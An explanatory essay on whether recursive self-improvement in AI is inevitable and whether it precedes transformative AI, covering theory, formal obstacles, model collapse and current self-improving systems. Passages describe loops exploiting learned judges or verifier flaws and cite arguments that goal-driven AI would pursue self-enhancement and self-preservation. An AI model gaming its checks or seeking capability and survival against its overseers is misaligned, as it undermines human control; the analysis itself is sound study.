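# Is recursive self-improvement in AI inevitable, and will it come before or after transformative AI?

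## What counts as recursive self-improvement, transformative AI and inevitability

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the process in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help to build better ones still. Transformative AI (TAI) is AI that brings about a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. People often claim that RSI will happen because nothing fundamental stands in its way and it would help with nearly any task. Another common claim is that nobody knows whether RSI will come before or after TAI. Both claims are hard to assess because people use "recursive self-improvement" for anything from a programmer with a coding assistant to a laboratory with no humans in it, and because "inevitable" covers several separate predictions.

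The idea of recursive self-improvement is older than the term. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British mathematician I. J. Good (1966) imagined a machine that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. (He drafted the paper in 1963, and most later authors date it to 1965.) Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines. Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. He called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention humanity need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

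Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. His premises yield one better machine, but an explosion requires that machine to design a better one, which designs a better one again, and so on. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that Good left this repetition implicit. Even endless repetition doesn't guarantee an explosion. Suppose, for illustration, that the first machine designs a successor 50% more capable than itself, that the successor manages a gain of 25%, the next one 12.5%, and so on. The machines could keep designing better successors forever without reaching 2.4 times the first machine's capability. J. S. Hall similarly argues that if humans are clever enough to build an artificial mind equal to their own, that mind can build another of the same level, but it doesn't follow that either can improve without limit.

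The term "recursive self-improvement" appears a generation later in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), which defined a "seed AI" as an AI designed for self-understanding, self-improvement and recursive self-improvement. The same text also uses "recursive self-enhancement". It is unclear whether Yudkowsky coined the term, but he certainly popularised it, partly through a debate with the economist Robin Hanson in late 2008, which LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* documents ("foom" is slang for a sudden takeoff). Yudkowsky argued that recursive self-improvement "should either flatline or blow up", because anything in between would need exactly the right rate of diminishing returns. Hanson expected improvements to accumulate gradually, without a sharp change, according to a wiki entry on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research.

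Yudkowsky's glossary entry distinguishes self-improvement from recursive self-improvement. *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety* (Turchin, 2018) defines self-improvement as an agent changing itself to reach its goal better. The process is recursive when the agent makes several such changes in a row and uses the results of earlier ones to make later ones. For example, a student improves by memorising more facts, but learning how to study also makes the student better at improving. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) calls this getting "better at getting better".

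### Five degrees of RSI

Later authors have stretched the term in both directions. Ord uses it very inclusively, for cases where humans still do almost all of the work as well as cases where AI does all of it, and for gains that explode as well as gains that fizzle out. Favaro and Clark, writing in 2026, reserved it for a technology that has fully automated its own improvement. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a paper by economists that appeared in September, found the usage so inconsistent that they built their analysis on narrower terms. Their table of definitions has four entries, one of which carries a warning that being able to automate research is different from automating it. With that warning turned into a category of its own, there are five degrees:

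- AI assists researchers. People direct the work and do part of it, and what the AI contributes goes into the next AI system.
- AI could do all the research. It can make technological improvements at least equal to those of human researchers, autonomously and at equal cost. Cunningham and colleagues call this "R&D automatability".
- AI does all the research. AI systems develop their successors without human researchers. This is full automation of AI research.
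- Progress accelerates while outside inputs stay fixed. AI capabilities improve faster and faster with no growth in human labour, computing hardware or anything else from outside the loop. This is self-sustaining acceleration.
- Capability goes to infinity in finite time. This is an intelligence explosion in the mathematical sense.

An AI industry could skip stages on this list or stop at any of them. For example, AI might become able to automate research without actually doing so. The phrase "at equal cost" makes automatability a demanding standard, since a system that reproduces a researcher's work for ten times the researcher's salary doesn't meet it. Even after a system meets that standard, laboratories might still employ people for years, because organisations adopt technology slowly or because the law requires a human in the process.

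Full automation doesn't guarantee acceleration either, a criticism Cunningham and colleagues make directly of Good. If ideas become harder to find, or if the loop runs short of some input such as data or experiments, a laboratory staffed entirely by AI could still make progress at a steady or falling rate. Self-sustaining acceleration also doesn't require full automation, because outside inputs can be present as long as they don't grow. A laboratory that keeps the same 500 human researchers and the same chips year after year, and whose models still improve faster each year, meets the definition. The acceleration need not last. Cunningham and colleagues allow for growth spurts, in which the loop is strong enough for a while and then weakens.

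"Intelligence explosion" has both a loose and a mathematical sense. The loose sense, which is closer to what Good described, is a very rapid rise in capability driven by RSI. In the mathematical sense, capability reaches infinity in a finite time. For example, if each generation of AI doubled the capability of the last and took half as long to build, starting from a year, infinitely many generations would fit into two years. Ord shows that growth can also outrun every exponential and still stay finite at every date, so even extreme acceleration does not imply a mathematical explosion. He doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to reach infinity. The equations approximate only part of the curve, just as exponential growth often describes the early part of a process that later levels off.

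### What the "self" is

The word "self" causes as much confusion as "recursive". Three cases pull its meanings apart.

A compiler translates the source code people write into instructions a machine can run, and an optimising compiler also rearranges those instructions so that they run faster. If programmers write an optimising compiler in the language it compiles, they can run it on its own source code to get a faster compiler. This is self-improvement in the strictest sense, because the tool and the thing it improves are the same program. But the new compiler performs the same optimisations as before, only sooner, so a second pass has little left to improve. Turchin, drawing on Yampolskiy, puts the total gain at around 20% before it levels off. A commenter under *Sustained Strong Recursion*, a blog post from the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate, explained more generally that a function fed back into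 itself stalls if its output is flat or bounded. Literal self-modification is neither necessary nor sufficient for any of the five degrees.

*RSI Is the New AGI*, a June 2026 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how Anthropic uses its Claude models to write code. By the company's own figures, Claude wrote or co-wrote 80% of its code. This is the first degree, AI assisting researchers. Human engineers still organised the work, directed it and judged the results, and many observers noted that this is far from agents managing the whole endeavour. The share of code is also a poor guide to how far up the list a company has got, since some of the code goes into things like repairs to the customer interface, and writing code is only part of research. Here the self-improving unit is the whole company, people and model together. Turchin explicitly describes this option of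 treating an AI and the group working on it as the basic unit.

The same difference in meaning appears in company statements. Anthropic wrote that RSI systems had not yet been achieved, as Der Spiegel (2026) reported, while OpenAI wrote that it saw early signs of RSI in today's systems. The two statements are compatible if Anthropic means a self-running loop and OpenAI means AI assistance.

The third case is a model that designs a separate successor, perhaps with an entirely different architecture, while leaving its own code unchanged. The two systems can exist side by side, so "self" refers to a lineage or, more loosely, to AI as a kind of technology. Ord counts both this and a model editing its own files as RSI, and Turchin's catalogue of methods includes coding a new AI from scratch. Good's argument also covers this case, since his machine designs better machines. If the model does the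 whole job without human researchers, the developer has reached full automation. Whether the developer has also reached self-sustaining acceleration depends on whether the successor is enough of an improvement as an AI researcher, which can't be determined from a single act of design.

This broad reading of "self" fits the systems people build. According to the Alignment Forum's wiki entry, neural networks would have a harder time improving themselves than a purpose-built seed AI, because nobody designed them for it. That may be true of a network trying to edit itself, but the difficulty matters much less when a network helps train the next one.

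### How researchers measure AI progress

Anyone who claims that progress is accelerating has to specify what is progressing. One possibility is algorithmic efficiency, which rises when better methods reduce the computation a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. On one simple measure, the training computation needed to match the language-prediction accuracy of GPT-2, a 2019 model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, according to Cunningham and colleagues. That is roughly 2.5-fold a year.

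"Compute" is the field's word for computation. Training compute produces the finished model. Experiment compute is used for trial runs, in which researchers test ideas before committing to them. Inference compute is used to run a finished model, including one that is doing research. The distinction matters for RSI because a laboratory could have plenty of AI researchers but too few chips to test their ideas.

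Two measures of capability come up often. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. The evaluation organisation METR favours the time horizon, which measures the length of tasks a model can complete by how long they take a skilled person. A model with a time horizon of one hour succeeds on about half of the tasks that take such a person an hour. Cunningham and colleagues use the ECI in their calibration and say that both measures have flaws.

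Efficiency and capability can change independently. If there were a hard ceiling on what AI systems can do, developers could keep reducing the compute needed to reach it without ever exceeding it. Ord remarks that some recent models of an intelligence explosion actually describe an "efficiency explosion", in which a given amount of hardware runs ever more AI workers of unchanged quality. This would still be momentous, but it is a different event from the one in Good's paper, and an argument that establishes one doesn't automatically establish the other.

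### Transformative AI

TAI is usually defined as AI that causes a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Holden Karnofsky, of the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy, gave this definition in 2016. It is based on the AI's consequences and doesn't specify how the system works, how closely it resembles a human mind, or whether one system or thousands bring about the change.

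"Transformative AI" can mean AI that could transform the economy or AI that has already done so, and the choice of meaning can change whether RSI comes before or after it. The gap between the two may be long, because firms have to buy AI and reorganise around it, and governments have to permit it. Suppose AI systems become able to do most office work, offices take ten years to adopt them, and AI research becomes fully automated in the second of those years. RSI, in the sense of full automation, would then come after AI that could transform the economy but before AI that had transformed it.

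TAI is easy to confuse with artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. AGI refers to breadth of ability, and Turchin describes it as the ability to solve all types of problem, though not equally well. Superintelligence is a level of ability far above the human one, and Good's ultraintelligent machine is an early version of the idea. *Intelligence Explosion* (Muehlhauser and Salamon, 2012) treats human-level AI and the vastly superhuman AI that might follow it as separate claims. Neither AGI nor superintelligence would necessarily be transformative. An AGI that costs more to run than the people it could replace might leave the economy much as it was, as might a superintelligence that never left the laboratory. TAI might also arrive without either, if a collection of specialised systems brought about an industrial revolution.

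RSI doesn't require AGI either. Turchin argues that self-improvement could start in a system that is good at writing code but has little general intelligence. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish more generally between narrow capabilities, which are useful for improving AI algorithms, and broad ones, which are useful across the economy. If AI systems develop one kind without the other, either RSI or TAI could arrive without the other soon following.

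### Four claims inside "inevitable"

Someone who calls RSI inevitable is usually making four claims at once:

- RSI is possible. No law of physics, computation or logic rules it out.
- Someone would have reason to pursue it, whether AI systems themselves or their developers.
- The loop would sustain itself once it had started.
- No one could stop it, or no one who could would choose to.

These claims need different kinds of evidence. Whether recursive self-improvement is possible is a theoretical question. The claim that there would be a reason to pursue it could be true in two ways. An AI system might conclude that becoming more capable would serve whatever goal it has. This is an instance of instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same intermediate ones. Or the developers might want a better product, in which case the AI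 need not want anything. Whether the loop sustains itself depends on measurable quantities, such as how much a more capable model adds to research. Whether anyone would stop it depends on politics and institutions, so facts about algorithms can't settle it.

The strength of the claim that RSI is "inevitable" also depends on the degree of RSI. AI assistance is no longer debated because it has already happened. Ord's examples include an AI search for better training methods in 2016 and an AI-designed algorithm for multiplying matrices in 2022. Hardly anyone argues that capability will inevitably reach literal infinity. The serious disagreement is about full automation and self-sustaining acceleration.

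At those degrees, the claims of possibility, motive and a self-sustaining loop can all be true while the claim that nobody will stop it is false. Suppose that AI systems can do every part of AI research as cheaply as human researchers, that the leading companies expect large profits from letting them, and that the resulting loop would accelerate without more chips or staff. If a government then forbids developers to remove people from the process, the loop doesn't run, even though the technology works and the companies have a motive to use it. Cunningham and colleagues consider a milder outcome possible, in which political and regulatory constraints substantially slow deployment even after the technical conditions for acceleration are in place.

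Even partial restrictions could defeat the claim that RSI is inevitable. Ord lists several that legislators, industry bodies or the companies themselves could adopt, including careful monitoring, a requirement of meaningful human control, pauses at set levels of capability, bans on particular approaches and limits on how much capability may rise in a month. Under a monthly limit, AI systems could still do all the research. That would be RSI in the sense of full automation, but without the acceleration that people usually have in mind when they call RSI inevitable.

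## Whether anything in principle prevents an AI from improving itself

The simplest argument that RSI is possible has three premises. First, people make AI systems through intellectual work, which includes thinking up designs, writing training code, running experiments and interpreting the results. Second, machines can do that kind of work. Third, a machine that does it at least as well as its makers could make a better machine. Good's argument has the same structure but starts with a machine far above the human level, which this version doesn't need.

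The third premise has a gap, because a machine that exactly equals its makers might only be able to build another like itself. To get a better machine, we also have to assume that the method used to build the first one can still be improved.

### Chalmers's version

The philosopher David Chalmers supplies the missing assumption in *The Singularity* (2010). He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far above that human as that human is above a mouse. He argues that there will be AI, that AI will lead to AI+, and that AI+ will lead to AI++. He calls the middle step the extension premise and states it as "If there is AI, there will be AI+ (soon after, absent defeaters)."

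"Soon after" means within decades. A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a lack of interest or a ban. Chalmers therefore argues only about what would happen without defeaters, and he thinks the most likely defeater is a lack of motivation or deliberate prevention.

Chalmers argues for the extension premise on the grounds that people will probably build AI by an "extendible" method, one that they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction isn't extendible, because it produces human-level intelligence but doing it better doesn't produce geniuses. Copying a human brain in software isn't clearly extendible either, since beyond some point a more accurate copy is no more intelligent. Machine learning seems extendible, because developers can improve the learning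 algorithm or train for longer. An opponent would have to hold that humans are at or near the upper limit of intelligence, or that our ability to build minds stops exactly at our own level. Chalmers finds both unlikely, and so far the methods of machine learning have been very extendible.

The extension premise doesn't require RSI, since human engineers could do the extending. Recursion enters with the step from AI+ to AI++, where Chalmers assumes that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems (the proportionality thesis). Suppose people can build a system 10% more capable than themselves. If the thesis holds, that system can build one at least 10% more capable than itself, and 49 such generations are enough for a hundredfold gain. The thesis only has to hold for one type of system, over enough generations to get far beyond humans.

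He also shows that the argument doesn't need a single quantity called intelligence. Any ability will do if having more of it makes a system proportionately better at building systems that have it, and programming skill is one of his examples. Proportionality is the weakest assumption, because each gain might make the next one smaller, so the loop might not sustain itself once started. The objections below are more basic, because each implies that the loop couldn't start at all or would stall almost immediately.

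### Self-reference and the limits of proof

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed a program that can reason coherently about its own replacement, despite the many paradoxes in logic about statements that refer to themselves. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a machine whose software has two parts. One part deals with the outside world and may start out quite bad at it. The other part searches for proofs, starting from axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's initial code, whatever the designers know about the environment, and a utility function, which scores how well the machine is doing.

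The proof searcher looks for a rewrite of the machine's code, together with a proof that making this rewrite now gives higher expected utility than leaving the code alone. Once it finds both, the machine makes the rewrite, which may replace any part of the code, including the proof searcher. Leaving the code alone includes the option of searching longer for a better rewrite, so a valid proof also shows that waiting isn't worthwhile. Schmidhuber concludes that every rewrite is globally optimal, given the axioms and the machine's resources.

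So the problem is the demand for proof, not self-reference alone. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic contains true statements it can't prove, so even with unlimited computing power the machine must pass up improvements whose value it can't prove. A real machine must also pass up those it can't prove in the time and memory it has. Schmidhuber isn't troubled by this because, he writes, humans can't do much either where there is no proof. But engineers routinely adopt changes that did well in a trial, without proof that they are improvements.

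Löb's theorem, a related result, poses a problem even for a machine with plenty of resources. Suppose an agent takes an action only after proving, in some formal system, that the action is safe, and it is designing a successor that follows the same rule in the same system. The agent can't check each of the successor's future actions in advance (if it could, it would have little need for a successor), so it needs a general guarantee that any action the successor proves safe is safe. But by Löb's theorem, if a system of this kind can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can already prove the statement itself. An agent that proved the guarantee for every action could therefore prove that every action is safe, including disastrous ones.

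Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle. The agent can still vouch for a successor that uses a weaker formal system, but then each generation has to use a weaker system than the last.

There are partial ways around it. *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*, a forum post, proposes that a program X accept a successor Y only if standard arithmetic proves that Y can't lose in fewer steps than X, where "losing" is whatever outcome X must avoid. X's designers built it so that it can't lose in one step, so Y can't either. That means X can't lose in two steps, so Y can't lose in two, and so on. X only has to prove that its successor is no worse than X, not that it is safe. The proof that the whole chain is safe still assumes that arithmetic proves only true things, which X itself can't prove. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski asks which properties "tile", meaning that they persist as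 an agent modifies itself or builds others, and sketches results for agents that maximise expected utility.

This research is mostly about safety. Fallenstein and Soares, in *Vingean Reflection*, want an agent to reason reliably about its future versions, even when those versions are far more intelligent than it is. The obstacle makes that reliability hard to guarantee, but it doesn't prevent improvement. Nobody proved that today's language models would be better than the previous ones before training them. Developers trained the models, tested them and kept the ones that did well, and an AI system can do the same.

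However, a test covers only the cases in it. Yampolskiy adds that almost any change involves a trade-off, so a tester needs some way to weigh, for example, better chess against worse poker. He also says that nobody knows how to test for intelligence above the tester's own level. Finally, he worries that bugs too minor to show up in testing could build up over generations, like mutations, until the system fails or starts to misjudge its own successors.

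A more surprising problem has turned up in coding agents that edit their own code. These systems build a tree of modified versions, usually branching from whichever version scores highest on a programming benchmark. Wang, Piękos and colleagues found in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that this score can be a poor guide to how much further a version can improve itself, so the highest-scoring version isn't necessarily the best one to branch from.

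A self-improvement loop can also adopt useless changes by chance. If it tries 100 useless changes and its test passes 5% of them by luck, it will adopt about five. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) concludes that a loop should run without a human only if it keeps the old version and somebody has measured how reliable the test is. Those conditions make mistakes detectable and reversible, which is about as much as ordinary engineering offers, but they don't restore the certainty of a proof.

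### The bootstrap fallacy

For a long time the best argument against self-improving machines was that every attempt to build one had failed. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, reports that many researchers called the idea of an unboundedly self-improving machine the "bootstrap fallacy", having watched one learning program after another make progress and then stop improving. The standard examples were AM and Eurisko, two programs by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that searched for new concepts and rules. They came closest to the kind of learning people hoped for, but also stalled. Every structure such a program adds gives it more combinations to search, so the search gets harder as the program succeeds.

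The mathematician John von Neumann suspected that there is a critical level of complexity below which machines that build machines produce ever simpler ones, and above which they can produce ever more complex ones. Hall calls this threshold the complexity barrier. If it exists, the failures of AM and Eurisko may show only that both programs were below it.

Hall offers evolution and the scientific community as counterexamples. By the logic of the bootstrap fallacy, evolution should have stalled at single-celled life, because it also searches a space that grows with everything it builds. Since it didn't, there must be some way of keeping the search manageable. The scientific community also has no obvious upper bound on what it can learn, even though each scientist has a limited memory and dies. Machines with human-level intelligence could in principle form a similar community. Hall concludes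 that unlimited self-improvement is possible but would need many AIs at the level of research scientists.

The comparison with science is persuasive about the growth of knowledge, but it proves less than Hall claims. Scientists don't redesign their own brains, and they constantly take in new information from experiments. The example therefore supports the idea that a community of machines could improve itself by investigating the world, but it gives little reason to think a program could do so by thinking about itself in isolation.

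The record of failure depended heavily on its time, as one of Hall's forecasts shows. He called automatic programming one of the most poorly developed parts of AI and expected the first human-level AIs to be secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers. Programming has since become one of the things AI systems do best. That doesn't refute the bootstrap fallacy, since writing code for people isn't unbounded self-improvement. But the earlier failures are weak evidence about current systems, because they involved programs that could barely write code.

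Yampolskiy describes a version of the barrier that doesn't depend on past failures. Perhaps no mind is complex enough to understand itself, just as a squirrel can't understand how its own brain works. A system might also lose an understanding it once had as it grew more complex. He calls this the Munchausen obstacle, after the baron who claimed to have pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair. In a stricter variant, a system that simulates itself completely uses all of its memory on the simulation and has none left to record the result.

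Both versions assume that an improver must fully understand what it improves. Evolution improved brains without understanding anything. The people who train neural networks can't explain most of what goes on inside them, but they reliably make better ones. An AI that trains a successor would need to understand training procedures and test results, as its human predecessors did, but it wouldn't need to simulate itself.

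### Computational limits

Other limits follow from physics and the theory of computation, and Yampolskiy lists many of them. Physics limits how fast any device can compute and how little energy it can use. Some problems have no algorithm that solves them. Others already have a perfect solution, so a program that plays checkers perfectly can't get any better at it. For still others, if a widely held but unproven assumption is correct, no method finds exact answers quickly, so past some point better results require more hardware.

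These limits are real, but they also apply to people, and none of them lies at the human level. Chalmers remarks that it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach the upper bound of intelligence. The same reply applies to a proof described in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, that no finite amount of internal self-modification can lift a system out of its computability class. The proof is a good reason not to confuse recursive improvement with unlimited improvement. But a programmable calculator and a supercomputer can belong to the same class if we ignore memory limits, so a system can improve enormously without leaving its class.

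Rice's theorem looks like a more serious obstacle, because it shows that no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary program has some interesting property of behaviour, such as being very intelligent. This would prevent a machine from improving itself by trying every possible string of code. But as Yampolskiy acknowledges, the theorem doesn't apply in the same way to programs designed for a purpose, which are the ones a competent engineer would test.

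He also tries to prove that intentional RSI is impossible. Suppose a program can't solve a certain problem, but then modifies itself and solves it. The program made the modification itself, so the modification counts as part of its way of solving the problem. The program could therefore solve the problem all along, which contradicts the assumption.

The proof uses "can't" to mean both "can't now" and "can't ever". Someone who speaks no French can't translate a French novel today, but she could, without contradiction, learn French and then translate it. If we count every ability a system could eventually gain as one it already has, then by definition nothing ever improves, including students and scientists.

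An argument from information, which Yampolskiy attributes to Mahoney, is harder to answer. If a program outputs an improved version of itself, which outputs a further one, and so on, without outside input, then anyone who has the first program can reconstruct the millionth by running the process and counting to a million. The only extra information needed is the number, which takes about 20 bits. In this sense the millionth program contains hardly any more information than the first.

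A system can gain ability without gaining information. A few axioms implicitly contain a vast number of theorems, and working them out is useful to whoever needs them. The argument also assumes that the self-improvement loop receives no information from outside. A system that runs experiments, or checks its ideas against something it didn't invent, takes in new information at every step. So the argument doesn't rule out recursive self-improvement, but it suggests that the loop needs a connection to the outside.

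### Training on their own output

Experiments with neural networks support the same conclusion. In a 2024 study in *Nature*, Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of models, each on data generated by the one before. The models first lost the rare cases in the tails of the distribution and then degenerated, a process known as model collapse.

Suppose a turn of phrase occurs on average once in every 1,000 sentences, and a model produces 1,000 sentences to train its successor. There is a 37% chance that none of them contains the phrase. If none does, the successor can't learn the phrase, and neither can any later model. These losses accumulate because nothing in the loop can restore a lost phrase.

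Critics of RSI have good reason to cite this result, because training on its own output is the most obvious way for a model to improve itself. Chen and colleagues also describe a theoretical version by Zenil, in which a model degenerates if the share of outside information in its training data shrinks towards zero. But later work suggests that developers can counter collapse by mixing in real data, having the model look things up, or controlling which of its outputs get into the next training set. The survey concludes that loops without outside information do degrade, as the theory predicts, but that no practical system has to run one. Nobody knows how much outside information is needed to prevent this.

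That information can come from checking the model's own answers, not only from human writing. Suppose a model gets one maths problem in ten right and an independent checker discards the wrong answers. If the model trains only on the rest, it learns from data much better than its average output, even though it wrote all of it. Some systems also invent the problems. In Absolute Zero and R-Zero, which Chen and colleagues describe, a single starting model learns both to pose problems and to solve them, with no human-made tasks. Such methods work well where a program can check the answers, but they tend to collapse when the data selection fails or the reward doesn't reflect reality.

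Without any check on their work, models mostly repeat themselves. In the Mirror Loop study, models from three providers criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds. The amount of new information per round fell by 55%, as the models increasingly rephrased what they already had. A single verification step in the third round got them to add new information again.

Chen and colleagues generalise from cases like these. On their account, every self-improvement loop amounts to a claim that some signal can take the place of human judgement, and the loop can't rise above the quality of that signal. They rank the signals by reliability:

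- Formal verifiers, such as proof checkers, never accept a wrong answer, but they cover few tasks.
- Running the code and testing it is reliable but incomplete, because a program can pass its tests and still be wrong.
- Learned judges, such as a language model that grades answers, are limited by their own competence, and the system under training can learn to exploit them.
- A model's own confidence is the cheapest signal and the easiest to game. Training on it tends to reinforce the mistakes the model is surest about.

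Self-improvement has worked best near the top of this list. The survey rightly calls this a qualitative pattern, not a measured law. Nearly three quarters of the papers date from 2026, so there has been little time for serious criticism of most results, and AI companies' internal work is included only where they have published it. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) proposes a bolder claim as a law: "No loop creates capability; every gain is imported." A model that starts with no human tasks and becomes much better at mathematics fits this law only if we count the answer checker as the import, which makes the law close to true by definition.

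The need for a signal is a serious objection to RSI in principle in only one case, which is choosing research questions, because no program can check such a choice. One benchmark in the survey asked twelve leading models to judge 1,099 research proposals, and they were consistently too optimistic. Chen and colleagues add that judging proposals is easier than the other half of the problem, which is noticing when a question that still looks good by the current criteria is no longer worth answering. But human researchers manage this with brains that are physical systems and plenty of slow, noisy feedback from the world, so the problem looks unsolved rather than impossible.

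### Loops that already run

Several systems now improve AI systems or their components without a person approving each step, but people fixed important parts of the process in advance.

AlphaEvolve, which Google introduced in 2025, uses language models to propose changes to a program. An automatic evaluator scores each candidate, and the best ones become the starting point for further changes. It has found faster code for the matrix multiplications that neural networks rely on, a better way of scheduling jobs in data centres, and simplifications to the circuits of AI chips. According to *Veritas* (2026), Google's production systems now use scheduling rules that AlphaEvolve found. AlphaEvolve could change the programs people gave it, but it couldn't change what counted as a better program, and it wasn't rewriting itself. Its discoveries help AI development indirectly, by making computation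 more efficient.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, also from 2025, is closer to literal self-modification. It is a coding agent that edits its own code and keeps the new versions that do well in tests, which is Schmidhuber's idea without the requirement of proof. It can change its harness, meaning the instructions, tools, memory and control code that turn a language model into an agent, but the model itself stays the same. *Veritas* reports that agents of this kind have raised their scores on SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench, which test programming and command-line work, and the agents did not control those tests.

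The A-Evolve-Training system changed a model's weights, the numbers that a network learns. Chen and colleagues consider it the published system closest to one that develops its own successors. Over several weeks and four rounds, with no human involved, it ran all of post-training (the stage that turns a raw language model into a useful one) for a 30-billion-parameter model. It proposed changes to the data and the training recipe, launched the runs, read the results and decided what to keep. Its entry scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard, where the best human entry scored 0.87, and came eighth out of roughly 4,000.

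Partway through, the system's internal measure of progress kept reaching record highs while its results on the external target did not improve. The system detected the mismatch and began to treat a high internal score as a warning sign. This is a small but direct counterexample to the idea that a loop can never detect a fault in its own measure of progress. The system could detect the fault because it could compare its internal score with its results on the external target. People had set the objective and the range of changes it could try, and it couldn't alter either.

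In all the self-improvement loops that *Veritas* discusses, the verifier is a program that existed before the loop began. If the verifier has a flaw, the loop will optimise for the flaw. Liu and van der Schaar (2025) argue in *Position* that the improvement process itself is also rigid and carries over poorly from one kind of task to another, and that a truly self-improving agent would have to assess and adapt the way it learns. Most present systems get better at a task while their method of improvement stays much as people designed it. They are therefore only part of the way to RSI by Yampolskiy's standard, which requires a system to get better at getting better.

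Researchers can also easily overestimate how much of a gain comes from recursion. A system that makes thousands of attempts will find some good ones even if no attempt builds on another. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) therefore evaluates studies by whether they compared their loop with a non-recursive method on the same budget and measured the result on tasks that weren't used to choose the changes. Chen and colleagues report that a better search procedure can sometimes replace a larger language model in systems like AlphaEvolve. So some apparent self-improvement is the work of the people who designed the search.

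### How far the argument reaches

When Yampolskiy wrote in 2015, no working RSI software existed, and he considered even its possibility unproven. The loops that now run show that RSI is possible for narrow improvements that a program can check, but they don't show that AI research can be fully automated. The case for that still rests on an argument like Chalmers's rather than a demonstration: people do this work, people are physical systems, and there is no good reason to think that only brains could do it. I know of no premise in this argument that the objections above overturn.

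The argument also doesn't establish how quickly AI would improve. Chalmers's "soon after" allows decades for each step, but his basic argument for the step from AI+ to AI++ doesn't support even that timing. He supports it with a separate premise, that AI+ systems will run on much faster hardware than brains do. Someone could accept everything else he says, reject that premise, and expect each generation of AI to take as long to develop as the last.

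The argument also doesn't imply that improvement would continue without limit. Chalmers expects physics to stop the process at some point, and his argument requires only enough generations to get well past the human level. Chen and colleagues describe a more modest possibility, in which self-improving systems accumulate tested procedures while the model that uses them becomes more capable only slowly. The three premises at the start of this section are as compatible with that outcome as with an intelligence explosion.

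## Whether self-improvement would help with nearly any task

An AI system that could improve itself wouldn't necessarily have a reason to. The usual argument that it would have one is that greater ability helps with almost any task. An AI trying to cure a disease and one trying to make as many paper clips as possible have little in common, but both would do better if they were more capable, so both have a reason to improve themselves, which is an example of instrumental convergence.

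In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that any AI that pursues goals will have drives to understand how it works and to improve itself. He uses "drive" to mean a tendency that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". In a talk on the paper, he predicted that learning and self-improvement would lead almost every sufficiently powerful AI system to the same basic architecture, whatever its original design.

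In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argues that some intermediate goals would raise an agent's chances of success for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He lists cognitive enhancement, self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better technology and more resources. He dislikes calling such goals "drives" because the word suggests an inner urge. People file their tax returns without any urge to do so, because filing keeps them out of trouble that would interfere with what they do want.

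That thesis goes straight from self-improvement being useful to agents pursuing it. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, on *If Anyone Builds It*, the website for a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, does the same: "If AIs can improve themselves, they probably will." This combines three claims, that improvement would be useful to the agent, that the agent would see this, and that the agent would choose it over the alternatives. A taxi driver might earn more as a lawyer but never think of studying law, or might think of it and decide that the training would take too long. Bostrom supports the second claim by arguing that more intelligent agents are more likely to recognise what would serve their goals. That is plausible, but it doesn't establish the other two claims.

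### When improvement pays

Suppose a task takes an agent T hours, and h hours of self-improvement would make the agent s times as fast. If the agent improves itself first, it needs h + T/s hours in total, so self-improvement saves time only if h is less than T(1 − 1/s).

With s = 2, an agent facing a 100-hour task will finish sooner if it spends less than 50 hours on improvement. For a one-hour task, the limit is half an hour. No increase in speed justifies spending more than T hours on improvement, since even an infinitely fast agent can't save more time than the task would have taken.

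If the agent can reuse the improvement on n tasks of the same length, the limit rises to nT(1 − 1/s). An improvement that takes 50 hours and doubles the agent's speed isn't worth making for a single one-hour task, but it breaks even at 100 such tasks and saves 450 hours over 1,000 of them. The saving in total working time is the same if the tasks run in parallel, with 1,000 copies of a program each doing an hour's work, provided one copy can pass its improvement on to the rest without extra work.

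Self-improvement can be worth a few rounds or a great many, depending on how quickly improvements get harder to find. Take the 100-hour task again, and suppose the first doubling of speed takes 20 hours. The agent would then finish in 70 hours in total. Suppose each further doubling requires twice as much work as the last. The second doubling also takes 20 hours, because the agent now works twice as fast, and it brings the total down to 65. A third would bring the total back up to 72.5, so the agent should stop after two. If each doubling required the same amount of work as the first, another round would always save some time.

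In real cases, self-improvement may be worth less or more time than in this example. If the attempt has only a 20% chance of working, the agent should spend at most 10 hours on it before the 100-hour task, not 50. If half of those 100 hours are spent waiting for a chemical reaction, faster thinking shortens only the other half. But if the agent can't do the task without improving, and wants the result badly enough, it has a reason to improve however long that takes.

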